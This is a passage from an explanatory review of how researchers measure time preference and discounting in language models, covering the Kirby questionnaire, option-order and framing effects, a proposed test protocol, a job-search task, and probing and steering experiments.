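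The length of the delay also affects the models' own rates. Fish and colleagues tested four delays, and the one-month delay produced the highest rate in nine of their 16 models. But each model's highest rate was less than three times its lowest, which is too small a difference to explain the gap between about 5% in EconEvals and more than 50% on the Kirby questionnaire.

The size of the sums is a plausible explanation, but these experiments neither confirm it nor rule it out. Mráz and Shenk varied the amounts while keeping the ratio between them constant, which is the right way to test this, but they combined the results across amounts.

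The role that the prompt gives the model could matter more. A model advising a user should compare an offer with what the user could earn elsewhere, while a model playing a typical person should be impatient. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked DeepSeek how it knew its preferences, it replied that it had no personal preferences or use for money and had relied on a model of how people usually decide. If models do this whenever a prompt asks what they prefer, their answers are closer to predictions about people than to preferences of their own. But DeepSeek's explanation is also generated text, and may not describe how it reached its answer.

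Ross and colleagues compared two roles, but only for choices involving gambles and losses. GPT-4 behaved differently when it played a teenager or a senior citizen than when it advised one. A similar test of time preference would have a model choose between the same sums and delays as an adviser, as a described person and as itself. Mazyaki's persona prompts come closest to this but don't include an adviser role.

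The choice of fitted function can also distort a comparison. An investor who discounts at a steady 5% a year values $1,000 in 50 years at $87 today. Fitting a hyperbola to that answer gives a k of 21% a year, but fitting one to the same investor's answer about a one-month delay gives 4.9%. A steady discounter can therefore look several times as impatient when the hyperbola is fitted to delays of decades as when it is fitted to a delay of a month. Ross and colleagues used a hyperbola for both models and people, which makes the comparison fair only if both discount hyperbolically. Rios-Sialer and colleagues acknowledge that AI agents may need a different class of functions.

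The remaining explanation is that newer models are more patient than older ones. The EconEvals results support this for some developers. Anthropic's models fell from 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.3% for Claude 4.5 Opus, and OpenAI's from 6.7% for GPT-4o to 4.9% for GPT-5. Google's rose from 7.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. All 16 models, released between May 2024 and November 2025, would look very patient next to Kirby's human controls, so changes within that period can't explain the dispute.

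The change may have come earlier, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, or it may be a change in competence. Only three of Ross's nine models passed a basic consistency test, whereas the models in EconEvals could apply a stated interest rate almost without error. Newer models in EconEvals were also more reliable. A model that can calculate a return has less need for the rule of thumb that money now is better than money later. But competence doesn't lead all models to the same discount rate, since the rates of the newer models in Ozer and Nti's experiment varied 20-fold.

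## Option order, wording and knowledge of the test

A respondent's choice between $54 today and $80 in 30 days shouldn't depend on which option comes first, but some language models choose mainly by position. Small changes in wording can also shift a model's answers. A model may recognise the test and answer as it expects a typical person would.

### Thirty models and two investments

Besides the MCQ-27, Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a choice between two investments. One pays $20,000 in six months, and the other pays $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. In most prompts, they add a deadline between one month and 50 years and instruct the model to pick the option with the greatest benefit by then. The other prompts have no deadline.

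The researchers combined ten deadline conditions (including "none") with three rewards, two option orders, two label styles (a/b and x/y) and eight framings to make 960 prompts per model. The framings change who is choosing (the head of a household, an individual or a committee), how much reasoning the model should give, or whether the prompt stresses tradeoffs or long-term thinking.

The return for waiting is high in this test. Choosing $100,000 at ten years over $20,000 at six months is equivalent to growth of about 18% a year, or about 40% if the later amount is $500,000. The table shows how often five of the models chose the long-term investment when the prompt had no deadline. Each percentage in the middle columns is based on 48 prompts.

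| Model | Long-term option second | Long-term option first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% | 55% |

Claude Sonnet's choices depended mostly on the order of the options, so its 55% average for the long-term investment is weak evidence that it found the two investments about equally attractive. It chose the long-term option on 45 of 48 prompts when that option came second and on 8 of 48 when it came first. Every prompt has a twin that differs only in order, so these totals imply that Sonnet chose whichever option came second in 37 to 40 of the 48 pairs. It chose the long-term investment in both orders in five to eight pairs, and the short-term one in both orders in at most three.

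Comparing the odds of a choice in each order helps to separate preference from the effect of position. Sonnet's odds of choosing the long-term option were 45 to 3, or 15, when it came second and 8 to 40, or 0.2, when it came first. Moving the option from first to second place multiplied Sonnet's odds by 75 and roughly doubled Claude Opus's. If position multiplies the odds in one order and divides them by the same factor in the other, taking the geometric mean of the two odds removes the effect of position. For Sonnet, this gives √(15 × 0.2) = 1.73, which corresponds to choosing the long-term option 63% of the time.

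This estimate depends heavily on the three prompts where Sonnet chose the short-term option even though the long-term one came second. With one such prompt instead of three, the corrected figure would be 75%, and with six it would be 54%. When position has this much influence, swapping the order reveals the bias but can't give a precise measure of the underlying preference.

Averaging over deadlines can mislead in the same way. Claude Opus almost always chose the long-term investment when there was no deadline or a deadline of ten years or more, and never with a shorter one. Four of the ten deadline conditions are of the first kind, so its average of 39% across all 960 prompts mostly reflects the researchers' choice of deadlines rather than a mild preference for the short term.

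### An order habit that comes and goes

With a deadline of one, two or five years, the $20,000 is the correct choice because only it arrives in time. Claude Sonnet chose it every time, so its tendency to pick the second option disappeared when the prompt gave a decisive reason to choose. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, by contrast, made nearly the same choices in both orders without a deadline, but picked the first option in every pair with a two-year deadline. The long-term option came first in half the pairs, so the model chose it exactly 50% of the time.

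Rios-Sialer and colleagues measure the effect of option order with order stability, the share of prompts on which a model makes the same choice after the two options swap places. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 92% without a deadline and 0% with a two-year deadline, so a researcher who checked for order effects on one kind of question would learn little about another. Order stability also doesn't show which position a model favours. Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret values below 50% as a tendency to choose the first option, but Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku favoured the second.

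Rios-Sialer and colleagues are more sceptical of the Claude models' correct answers than the evidence warrants. The models switch to the long-term investment when the deadline reaches ten years, which they attribute to a fixed rule ("under 10 years means short-term") instead of reasoning about when the money arrives. But the long-term investment pays out at ten years, so a model that reasoned correctly would switch at the same point. A test with a seven-year payout and an eight-year deadline would separate the two explanations.

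The other variations had less consistent effects. Changing the labels had little effect on most models when the deadline matched one of the payment dates, but a larger effect when the deadline was one to five years. The rate at which some models chose the long-term option shifted by more than 20 percentage points between framings. The size of the reward had little effect on most of the 30 models, but GPT-5.4 chose the long-term option 62.5% of the time at $100,000 and every time at the two larger sums.

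On the MCQ-27, the same order habit can produce quite different scores. Suppose a model always picks the second option.

| Layout | k | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward first, as in the original | 0.00016 | 100% |
| Delayed reward first | 0.25 | 100% |
| Order shuffled separately for each item | about 0.006 | about 72% |

The geometric mean of the first two scores is also about 0.006. Averaging over both orders would therefore make the model look moderately impatient, even though it ignored the money and the dates. Reporting the two orders separately reveals the problem.

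Even if a model uses an option's position only to settle close decisions, swapping the order of the options might move its switch point by one item in each band, which changes k by a factor of about 2.5. Rios-Sialer and colleagues don't describe swapping the order on the MCQ-27, so their scores could include an effect of this size.

### Do models repeat the psychology literature?

Psychologists have documented how changes in wording and scale also shift people's choices. The preprint *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* reports that language models show several of the same effects.

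| Effect | In people | In the models |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | More patient about large sums | Present |
| Sign | Discount gains more steeply than losses | Present |
| Hidden zero | More patient when the question spells out the zero payments | Present |
| Decimal | More patient when sums are uneven, such as $11.72 instead of $11.00 | Absent |
| Shape of the curve | Usually closer to a hyperbola | Exponential |

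An experimenter can produce the hidden-zero effect just by expanding "$20 now" to "$20 now and $0 in two weeks". *Causal Evidence for the Dependence of the Magnitude Effect* classes it as a framing effect because only the presentation of the decision changes. A respondent can have a good reason to treat large sums differently from small ones, but it is hard to see a good reason to answer differently when the question mentions a payment of zero.

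The preprint uses the last two rows of the table to argue that the models aren't simply repeating published findings from their training data. A model repeating those findings should discount hyperbolically and show the decimal effect.

The missing decimal effect is weak support for this argument, because few texts describe the effect. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, attributes it to three experiments by Fassbender and colleagues. For the magnitude effect, *Percent framing attenuates the magnitude effect in a preference-matching task* lists replications with many methods and samples, and with both real and hypothetical money. A model that had learned the well-known findings but not the obscure ones would show the magnitude effect and not the decimal effect.

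The exponential curve is better evidence, since hyperbolic discounting is one of the best-known ideas in the field. But a model might have learned the exponential curve from texts that describe exponential growth in loans, pensions and investments. Models also don't discount exponentially in every test. Mazeika and colleagues found hyperbolic discounting.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models a large set of experiments originally designed to document human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people on questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers on questions about beliefs. This split is hard to explain as simple repetition of the literature, because psychologists have also written extensively about mistaken beliefs. However, textbooks often give the correct answer to a question about beliefs alongside the typical mistake,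 so a model could have learned both patterns from published work.

A model could also pick up human biases without being trained on any psychology. People who write about their money may treat $20 as spending money and $20,000 as savings, and a model trained on such text would tend to choose the delayed reward more often when the sum is larger. Even if a test rules out recall of research papers, the model may still be imitating people.

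### Large sums and words about the future

The preprint's explanation is based on embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words and phrases. Words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. In the models' embeddings, large sums of money were closer than small ones to words about delay and the future. The preprint suggests that this closeness biases the models' choices, and that human biases may arise partly in the same way.

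This is a correlation, and the closeness could instead be a by-product of how people behave. People plan further ahead with large sums, so these sums often appear in texts about mortgages and retirement. Studies of pigeons and rats have failed to find the magnitude effect, which fits the idea that language plays a part, but animals differ from people in many other ways.

Stating the amounts in cents instead of dollars would test the explanation directly, since 5,000 cents is worth the same as $50 but is a larger number. If large numbers make a model more patient, it should choose the delayed reward more often when both options are in cents. If the model responds to value, its answers should stay the same.

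The hidden-zero effect allows another test, because in people it depends on which option the zero is added to. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) gives the example of someone who is indifferent between £100 today and £120 in 25 weeks. She prefers to wait if the first option is reworded as "£100 today and £0 in 25 weeks", but rewording the second as "£0 today and £120 in 25 weeks" has no effect. A model that had learned only that explicit zeros make people more patient might respond to both changes. Reproducing the asymmetry would be a closer match to people, although the model might have learned that too, since a few published papers describe it.

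### When the model recognises the test

The Kirby items, their scoring and typical human results are all public, so any of them may be in a model's training data. Although the questionnaire has no answer key to memorise, a model could reproduce typical human answers, or choose answers that give a low k because psychologists associate a low k with self-control.

Mazyaki and colleagues asked several models to explain their answers to the list of 20-cent payments, and the published transcripts show that models can recognise this kind of test. DeepSeek called the task a "classic experiment in economics and psychology", explained that it measures a discount rate and mentioned the economist David Laibson. It said it had estimated a rate commonly observed in such experiments. Gemini and Qwen also recognised the task or described their answers as simulations of typical human behaviour.

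DeepSeek's explanation of its calculation is flawed. It gave the increase from 14 to 20 cents as about 30%, which it described as a common threshold for waiting three weeks, but the increase is 43%. Its output also stated that people are more patient when both payments are in the future. Both payments are in the future in every question on this list, so this effect should have made its answer more patient. The explanation shows knowledge of this research, but it doesn't show that the model used the research to choose.

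DeepSeek switched to the later payment at question 7 the first time the researchers presented the list and at question 5 the second time, which lowers the implied discount rate from between 500% and 620% a year to between about 280% and 390%. When asked about the change, it replied that both answers were in a plausible range for people. Qwen moved from question 5 to question 4 and gave a similar reason.

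Researchers can check for memorised items by giving a model part of one, such as "$54 today or $55 in", and asking it to continue. The actual delay is 117 days, which a model is unlikely to produce by chance. Failing to complete the item doesn't prove that it was absent from the training data, since a model may recognise text that it can't reproduce.

Changing the questionnaire's items shows whether memory of the originals affects a model's choices. Suppose a model waits for $80 in 30 days instead of taking $54 today. If the delay becomes 120 days, a respondent with a k of 0.01 switches to the $54, because the delayed $80 is now worth about $36 to her. A model that had learned to answer "later" whenever it saw those two sums would still wait.

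One item in the small band offers $14 today or $25 in 19 days. Multiplying the sums by three gives $42 today or $75 in 19 days, which is almost the same as an original item in the large band, $41 today or $75 in 20 days. A respondent who weighs money against time should treat the two offers alike, and the magnitude effect can't explain a difference because the sums are nearly equal. If a model's answers differ across many such pairs, it is probably responding to the familiar numbers in the original items.

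Altered items can't distinguish a model's own tradeoff from its prediction of what a person would choose, because a model predicting a typical respondent would also adjust its answers for longer delays. It can help to ask the model, in a separate prompt, to predict the most common human answer to each item. If the predictions match the answers it gives "for itself", including on unfamiliar items, its k is probably a prediction about people. A mismatch would be evidence against this.

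### Does the questionnaire keep its structure?

Psychologists usually test for measurement invariance in stages, from weak conditions to strict ones. First, the same items must reflect the same underlying property in both populations. Second, a given difference in that property must have the same effect on the answers in both. Third, two respondents from different populations with equal amounts of the property must be equally likely to give each answer. A claim that a model is more patient than the average person depends on all three conditions.

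The first condition is already in doubt, because most models in *Sparks of Rationality* didn't respond to delay and premium in the steady way that discounting predicts. The researchers altered some models' internal activity to induce something like sadness, but this didn't reliably restore the pattern. Models with reasoning, including Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, often showed the pattern more weakly than Llama models. Because the failure varies between model families, evidence that the test works for one model doesn't show that it works for another.

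Researchers could test the strictest condition by matching people and model runs on their total number of delayed choices, then comparing answers item by item. If, among respondents with 16 delayed choices, 80% of people but only 30% of model runs chose the delayed reward on one item, that item would be working differently in the two groups.

Such an analysis needs many independent respondents. Strickland's team had 680 people, but 680 runs of one model are repeated measurements of one respondent. Testing 30 models provides fewer than 30 independent respondents, because many come from the same developer and share training data and methods.

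In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen gave several models standard tests of risk, time and social preferences, and examined whether these preferences are correlated as they are in people. They also report that the models reproduce familiar human biases. Correlations between tests are more informative than typical answers to each test, since a model could give typical answers without reproducing the correlations. But a model could also learn the correlations from text, so finding them wouldn't show what causes them.

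In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, Cherep et al. (2026) gave leading models a decision task developed for people and added nudges, such as defaults, suggestions and highlighted information. The models' behaviour often differed substantially from people's, and some models gave up too much to acquire information. A task that shows how people weigh effort against information therefore may not show the same about a model. This is a further reason for caution, but only indirect evidence about the Kirby questionnaire, because the experiment didn't involve delayed payments.

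Self-reports are a weaker check on the questionnaire for models than for people. In the 1999 study, participants who described themselves as impulsive tended to have a higher k. A model's description of itself and its answer to the $54 question are both short responses to prompts, and the same training could make them agree without affecting what the model does in a longer task.

### A protocol for giving the MCQ-27 to a model

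The following design keeps the 27 original items, so that the score can still be compared with earlier ones, and adds 21 others.

| Added items | Example | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| 9 rescaled items from the small band | $42 today or $75 in 19 days | Response to familiar numbers |
| 3 with a short delay and small premium | $79 today or $80 in 5 days | Use of the delay alone |
| 3 with a long delay and large premium | $57 today or $80 in 162 days | Use of the ratio alone |
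| 3 below the original floor | $80 today or $82 in 365 days | Rates below 5.8% a year |
| 1 with equal sums | $54 today or $54 in 117 days | Order habits, or preferring to wait |
| 1 with a smaller later sum | $55 today or $50 in 7 days | Always choosing "later" |
| 1 with equal dates | $54 today or $80 today | Reading the amounts |

The short-delay and long-delay items come in pairs with matching tie-points. Both examples in the table tie at a k of about 0.0025, and the other two pairs should tie near 0.016 and 0.10. A hyperbolic discounter should give the same answer to both items in a pair, while a respondent who looks only at the delay or only at the ratio may give different answers. An exponential discounter may also give different answers within some pairs, so one mismatched pair doesn't prove that the respondent is using a simple rule.

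The items below the floor should offer $81, $82 and $83 in a year against $80 today, which correspond to annual discount rates of 1.25%, 2.5% and 3.75%. A model that discounts at 3% a year waits only for the $83. A model that waits for all three has a rate below 1.25%, which may be zero or negative.

A respondent without a time preference has no reason to favour either option in the equal-sum item, so the item is useful for detecting order habits. If a model chooses the later payment in both orders, as Qwen3-8B might have done in the heroin-user role, the researcher should find out why before interpreting its patience.

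The researcher should present each item with its two rewards in both orders and label them with neutral words, such as "green" and "blue". In each order, each label should go with the later reward half the time. This separates a tendency to pick the second option from a tendency to pick one label. The researcher should also write at least three versions of the question, including one that gives the delay as a calendar date. Each item should start a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. A separate run with all 27 items in one conversation would be closer to how people take the questionnaire.

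The model should answer in four roles:

- as itself, with no persona
- as an adviser to a user whose circumstances the prompt describes
- as that user
- as a forecaster of what most people would choose

With five samples of each version, each item gets 60 answers per role (two orders, two label assignments, three wordings and five samples), so 48 items and four roles require 11,520 short answers. If the provider reveals the probability of each answer and the model answers without reasoning first, one request can replace the five samples, which reduces the total to 2,304 requests. Repeated samples are still necessary for reasoning models, because the answer depends on the reasoning that comes before it.

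More samples reduce only random variation within a prompt. With 60 answers and a true rate of 50%, the observed rate has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, but that doesn't include differences between wordings. Researchers should therefore calculate k for each wording and report the spread. If three wordings give 0.001, 0.004 and 0.02, an average with a narrow confidence interval would be misleading.

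Before collecting data, researchers should decide when a k is worth reporting. Fish and colleagues, for example, infer an interest rate only if a model's choices are sufficiently self-consistent. For the Kirby items, reasonable conditions would be at least 95% correct answers on the smaller-later and equal-date items, and k values that differ by less than a factor of 2.5 between the two orders. Answers to the paired items should also mostly agree with the k from the original 27 items. These thresholds are judgement calls. If a model doesn't meet them, the share of "later" answers for each item and order is more informative than a k.

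A report should include the exact model version and date, all prompts, the sampling settings, whether reasoning was on, and the number of refusals. It should give k separately for each role, order and reward size. If a model waits on all 27 original items, the report should state the rate as "below 5.8% a year", along with any tighter limit from the added items. Giving k as 0.00016 would make it look like a measured rate. Publishing the raw answers would let others apply a different scoring method.

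The added items have no human results yet. To compare models with people on these items, a researcher needs to give a few hundred people the same 48 questions, in the same wordings and orders.

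## What lies behind a model's answers

A language model could pass every check on option order and wording and still get a consistently low k. At least five different processes could produce that score:

- The model has a time preference of its own, and a weak one.
- It plays a patient person.
- It advises the user, for whom waiting is often the better deal.
- It computes the return on waiting and compares it with an interest rate.
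- It follows a surface rule, such as choosing the larger number.

All five can produce nearly the same answers on the Kirby questionnaire. Their predictions differ once a researcher changes the prompt.

| Reading | New role in the prompt | Real consequences for the model | A stated interest rate | Redesigned items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own time preference | Answers "as itself" stay the same | The same patience appears | Matters only if the model could invest | Choices follow amounts and delays |
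| Plays a person | Changes with the person | Patience need not carry over | Matters as much as it would to that person | Human quirks appear, such as the magnitude effect |
| Advises the user | Changes with the user's finances | No change unless the user is affected | Switches at the rate open to the user | Choices follow returns and the user's needs |
| Computes interest | No change | No change | Switches at the stated rate | One rate for all sums and delays |
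| Surface rule | No change | No change | No change | Fails when the cue no longer matches the return |

A model might choose $104 in a year over $100 today because it computes interest, because it acts as a good adviser to the user, or because it picks the larger number. Changing the prompt can help distinguish these explanations. If the prompt adds that savings accounts pay 8%, both a model that computes interest and a good adviser should take the $100. If the prompt says instead that the user will owe a $20 late fee tomorrow unless she finds some cash, the adviser should take the $100, but a model that only computes interest should still choose the $104. A model that picks the larger number chooses the $104 in both cases.

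These explanations of a model's answers can overlap. A model acting as an adviser may compute interest before recommending an option, and a model choosing according to a time preference should also consider interest if it can invest the money. Ross and colleagues note that no single discount rate is rational for money, because the right rate depends on economic conditions. A model that computes interest may therefore have to assume a rate.

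### Preference as a pattern and as a cause

Economists usually treat a preference as a pattern in choices. If an agent's choices are consistent enough, an economist can describe the agent as maximising a measure of value called utility, without knowing what goes on inside it. Many philosophers instead hold that a preference is an internal state that represents an outcome and causes the choices. On their view, two agents could behave identically even though only one has the preference.

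In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) looked for such a pattern in twelve models' choices between investments with different expected returns and risks. A language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster show that this conversion is mathematically identical to a standard economic model of choice, in which random noise is added to each option's utility and the chooser picks the option with the highest total.

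This identity holds for any scores, including those of a model that answers "A" regardless of the options, so it isn't evidence of a preference. Buchanan and Foster therefore also tested whether the scores behave as utilities should. The models almost never preferred an investment that was worse in both return and risk, and they ranked investments without contradicting themselves. But moving an option to another position could change its score, and adding a clearly inferior third option could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two to the other.

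Such shifts affect choices mainly when a model is close to indifferent. Suppose the later of two payments leads by 0.3 in logits, and whichever option comes second gains 0.5. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses the later payment 69% of the time when it comes second and 45% when it comes first. With a lead of 3, the figures are 97% and 92%. The Kirby questionnaire is especially sensitive to such shifts because the choices where the model is close to indifferent determine the discount rate, k.

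If a preference is a pattern of choices, a model's answer about hypothetical money is evidence of one only if it fits the model's other choices, including those with real results. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses Robert Stalnaker's definition of desire, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Answering "later" doesn't bring about any payment, so the answer is evidence of a desire only if the model would also wait for a larger reward when its output determined what happened.

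If a preference is an internal cause, researchers also need to show that the same internal state influences both the hypothetical answers and the real decisions. That state must concern when rewards arrive, not something that often goes with delay, such as risk.

### The case for and against

In *AI Wellbeing*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make the broader case for ascribing preferences to AI systems. They review theories of belief and desire and conclude that nearly all of them allow "language agents", programs that use a language model to plan and act, to have both. On Stalnaker's kind of theory, desire requires dispositions to act but no feelings. This kind of theory is so widely held that Schroeder, who opposes it, calls it the "standard theory" of desire.

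Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that language models' behaviour in games suggests the kind of planning that beliefs and desires require. They also reject the objection that a system whose only input is text can't understand prompts about the world.

The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, meaning they reproduce statistical patterns in text without understanding it. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a 2026 Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues write that models don't want anything because they aren't sentient, but that they behave as if they had preferences, which would be enough for the standard theory. The objection about sentience holds only under a stricter theory, in which wanting something also involves being disposed to have certain feelings about it.

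Instability is a better objection because it applies even if feelings don't matter. If a model is patient about wages but impatient about selling an asset, although the two problems are mathematically the same, it has a disposition to respond to certain descriptions rather than a general disposition to wait for money. People are also sensitive to wording, so the strength of the objection depends on how much of the pattern remains when the wording changes.

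The general debate also doesn't settle whether a model has a time preference. A model could want to help its users and not care when imaginary dollars arrive. It would then have no reason to refuse the larger, later sum, and its k would be as low as that of someone who values money equally at every date.

### Patience in a job search

Cook and colleagues estimated patience from a series of decisions instead of a choice between two sums, using a problem that the economist John McCall published in 1970. Each day, an unemployed worker receives a benefit and one job offer. She can accept the offer and earn its wage every day from then on, or reject it and get another offer the next day.

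A patient worker holds out for a high wage. The lowest wage she would accept is her reservation wage, R. By rejecting an offer of exactly R, she gives up R − b today, where b is the benefit. From tomorrow on, she gains G a day on average, where G is the average amount by which a new offer exceeds R, counting lower offers as zero. If β now stands for the daily discount factor, the gain is worth βG/(1 − β) today. At the reservation wage, the loss equals the gain:

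R − b = βG / (1 − β), which gives β = (R − b) / (R − b + G)

Suppose the benefit is $100 a day and offers follow a bell curve with a mean of $200 and a standard deviation of $50.

| Reservation wage | Average gain from a new offer (G) | β per day | Value today of $100 in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| $125 | $76.47 | 0.25 | less than 1 cent |
| $150 | $54.17 | 0.48 | 59 cents |
| $200 | $19.95 | 0.83 | $28 |
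| $250 | $4.17 | 0.97 | $83 |

Cook and colleagues added a daily chance that the worker dies, which makes future wages worth less. They showed each model a range of wage offers under many combinations of benefit, average wage, spread of wages and chance of death. They recorded a reservation wage only if the model's answers switched from mostly rejecting to mostly accepting as the offers rose. They then looked for a β that would explain that wage.

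The average β for most models was between 0.2 and 0.8, which is very low for a daily discount factor. At 0.8, $85 in a week is worth about $18 today, so a chooser with this β would take the immediate money on all 27 Kirby items. The models that took the questionnaire in the study by Rios-Sialer and colleagues had scores that imply waiting for the later reward on at least 15 of them. The comparison shows that it isn't safe to generalise that language models are patient, but it doesn't show that any one model is inconsistent, because the models were different.

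The low β may reflect a mistake rather than impatience. The basic prompt tells the model to maximise its lifetime income, so the chance of death is the only reason to discount. With a 1% daily chance of death, a worker in the example should hold out for about $271. With the same chance of death, a β of 0.8 implies accepting $192. A model that does so has failed to carry out the instruction, perhaps because it underestimates the value of waiting for a better offer.

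A model could also produce results like these by following a simple rule that ignores time. Suppose it accepts any offer above the average wage, so that R is always $200 in the example. Its implied β is 0.83 when the benefit is $100, 0.50 when it is $180 and 0.33 when it is $190, so the model appears much less patient as the benefit rises, even though its rule stays the same. If the benefit is above $200, no β fits, because the model accepts some offers that are lower than the benefit.

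Cook and colleagues' results fit this explanation for some models. Nearly every model's β had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 across scenarios, and when no β could be found, a common reason was that the reservation wage was below the benefit. In the two reasoning versions of Phi 4, a one-standard-deviation rise in the average wage raised the reservation wage by about 48, while a similar rise in the benefit raised it by only about 4. For Gemma 3 and the two Mistral Small models, the two effects were about equal, so the rule "accept anything above average" doesn't describe them.

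The daily chance of death had no clear effect on most models' reservation wages. In the example, raising it from 1% to 10% should lower the reservation wage of a worker with a β of 0.8 from about $192 to $180. The lack of a clear effect suggests that the models did not weigh future income properly, but this evidence is weaker if the researchers varied the chance only slightly.

### The same problem in other words

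Many models identified the problem as McCall's job-search problem, so Cook and colleagues rewrote it as a decision about when to sell a good or a financial asset. The table gives the implied β for the asset and job versions, at average settings and with the benefit below the average offer. The first column of figures is the share of identified reservation wages that some β could explain.

| Model | Explained by some β | β when selling an asset | β when seeking a job |
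|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 81% | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 71% | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 60% | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| OLMo 2 | 82% | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Phi 4 | 68% | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 43% | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 44% | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Mistral Small 3.1 goes from the least patient of the seven models to the second most patient. The two β columns correlate at about −0.24. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, but the columns show no sign of the agreement researchers often find when the same people take two discounting tests. OLMo 2's figures are also less certain, because it had a clear reservation wage in only 226 cases, compared with 1,080 for Gemma 3.

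Cook and colleagues suggest that knowledge of McCall's problem raised most models' apparent patience in the job version and lowered it in OLMo 2 and Phi 4, but they acknowledge that there may be other explanations. Either way, a β from one version poorly predicts the β from the other.

Cook and colleagues contrast these results with the dictator game, in which a model splits a sum of money with someone else. Most models offered about half, whatever the sum. They conclude that models' preferences are less coherent in complex tasks. The comparison is slightly unfair because, as they acknowledge, their model of fairness can explain almost any split, whereas McCall's model rules out many answers. Preferences in the simple game also depended on wording, and Llama 4's offers fell to zero when the researchers described the same split as a currency trade.

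Personas had almost no effect on the job search, explaining 6% or less of the variation in every model. This is some evidence that the models weren't role-playing the people in the prompts. But the personas may not have conveyed how patient those people were, and the instruction to maximise income left little room for individual tastes.

### Signals inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the internal causes of time-related choices in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model with 36 layers. Several methods pointed to layers 17 to 35. This range is more than half of the model, so the location is only approximate, but some components within it mattered much more than others.

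One method was probing, or training a simple classifier to read a property from a model's internal activity. The researchers paired short-term options such as "Firefighting and troubleshooting" with long-term ones such as "Culture-building and capability development". At layer 26, the probe identified the long-term option with 99.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to about 50% when the labels were randomly shuffled, so the probe was detecting a real difference.

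However, the difference was between texts that the researchers supplied. They put one option into the prompt and recorded the activity at its last token, before the model had chosen anything. The probe therefore shows that the model distinguishes short-term from long-term language, not that it prefers either. The options also differ in much more than timing, so someone may prefer building a culture to fighting fires for reasons unrelated to when the benefits arrive.

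Activation patching tests causes more directly. The researchers run the model on two similar prompts, copy part of its internal activity from one run into the other and see whether the answer changes. In one pair, both prompts offer a choice between $20,000 in six months and $500,000 in ten years, but only one includes the goal of getting the greatest benefit within eight months. The model chooses the $20,000 with this deadline and the $500,000 without it. Copying activity from the run with the deadline into the run without it had little effect at layer 20 but reversed the choice by layer 24.

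This is good evidence that the copied activity influences the choice. But following a deadline isn't a time preference, because someone who doesn't care about delay would also choose the only investment that pays out by the deadline. Of the 71 prompt pairs used for patching, 57 stated a time horizon in both prompts and only ten stated none. The experiment therefore mainly shows where the model applies an instruction about time.

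The same region's layer-24 attention component, which moves information between tokens, also helps the model classify goals such as cooking dinner or becoming a top chef as short-term or long-term. A probe in the region can also detect with about 95% accuracy whether a chain of arithmetic contains an error. Copying a single attention component restored about 90% of the difference between two runs in the smallest Qwen models but at most about 30% in larger ones, so a single location may be even harder to find in a frontier model.

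### Steering choices

Rios-Sialer and colleagues steered the model by taking the average difference in activity between long-term and short-term options and adding a multiple of it to the model's activity on new prompts. This worked best at layers 19 to 22, several layers before the one where the probe was most accurate. At the strongest usable setting, the relative odds of the long-term text rose by a factor of about 3.4. They calculated this from the average probability per token of two supplied answers on 20 test prompts, so it doesn't mean the model chose the long-term option 3.4 times as often.

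Steering also changed the model's answers to 13 open questions. When asked how a team should handle a major challenge, it wrote about resilience and shared vision when steered towards the long term, and about immediate communication and deadlines when steered towards the short term. Another language model rated these answers partly by counting words about time, so a change in vocabulary could raise the rating without any change in the advice.

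Rios-Sialer and colleagues acknowledge that the vector "may capture correlated features rather than purely temporal preference". They didn't give the steered model the Kirby questionnaire, so their experiment doesn't show whether steering would change its k.

Leng and Nguyen changed the implied discount rates of several models by steering the models along a direction identified from choices about risk. Steering towards risk-seeking lowered the discount rate, and steering towards risk aversion raised it. They report the opposite relationship in people, with more risk-averse individuals tending to be more patient.

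Leng and Nguyen conclude that one internal dimension governs both risk and time preferences. A simpler possibility is that the models treat later payments as less certain. A risk-averse model would then require a larger reward for waiting, even if it had no time preference. Repeating the experiment with prompts that guarantee both payments, or make them equally risky, would help distinguish between these explanations.

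Cook and colleagues had a similar difficulty with the job-search task. They made one steering vector for patience and another for risk tolerance and found no clear difference in how well the two worked. The risk vector moved Phi 4's β over a wide range, up to about 0.85, but had no effect on Gemma 3's.

Steering a signal can change a model's choices even if the signal isn't a time preference. To identify it as one, researchers would need to show that its strength without steering predicts the model's choices, and that changing it alters the return the model requires for waiting in several different tasks. Changing it should not affect the model's arithmetic, attitude to risk or understanding of deadlines.

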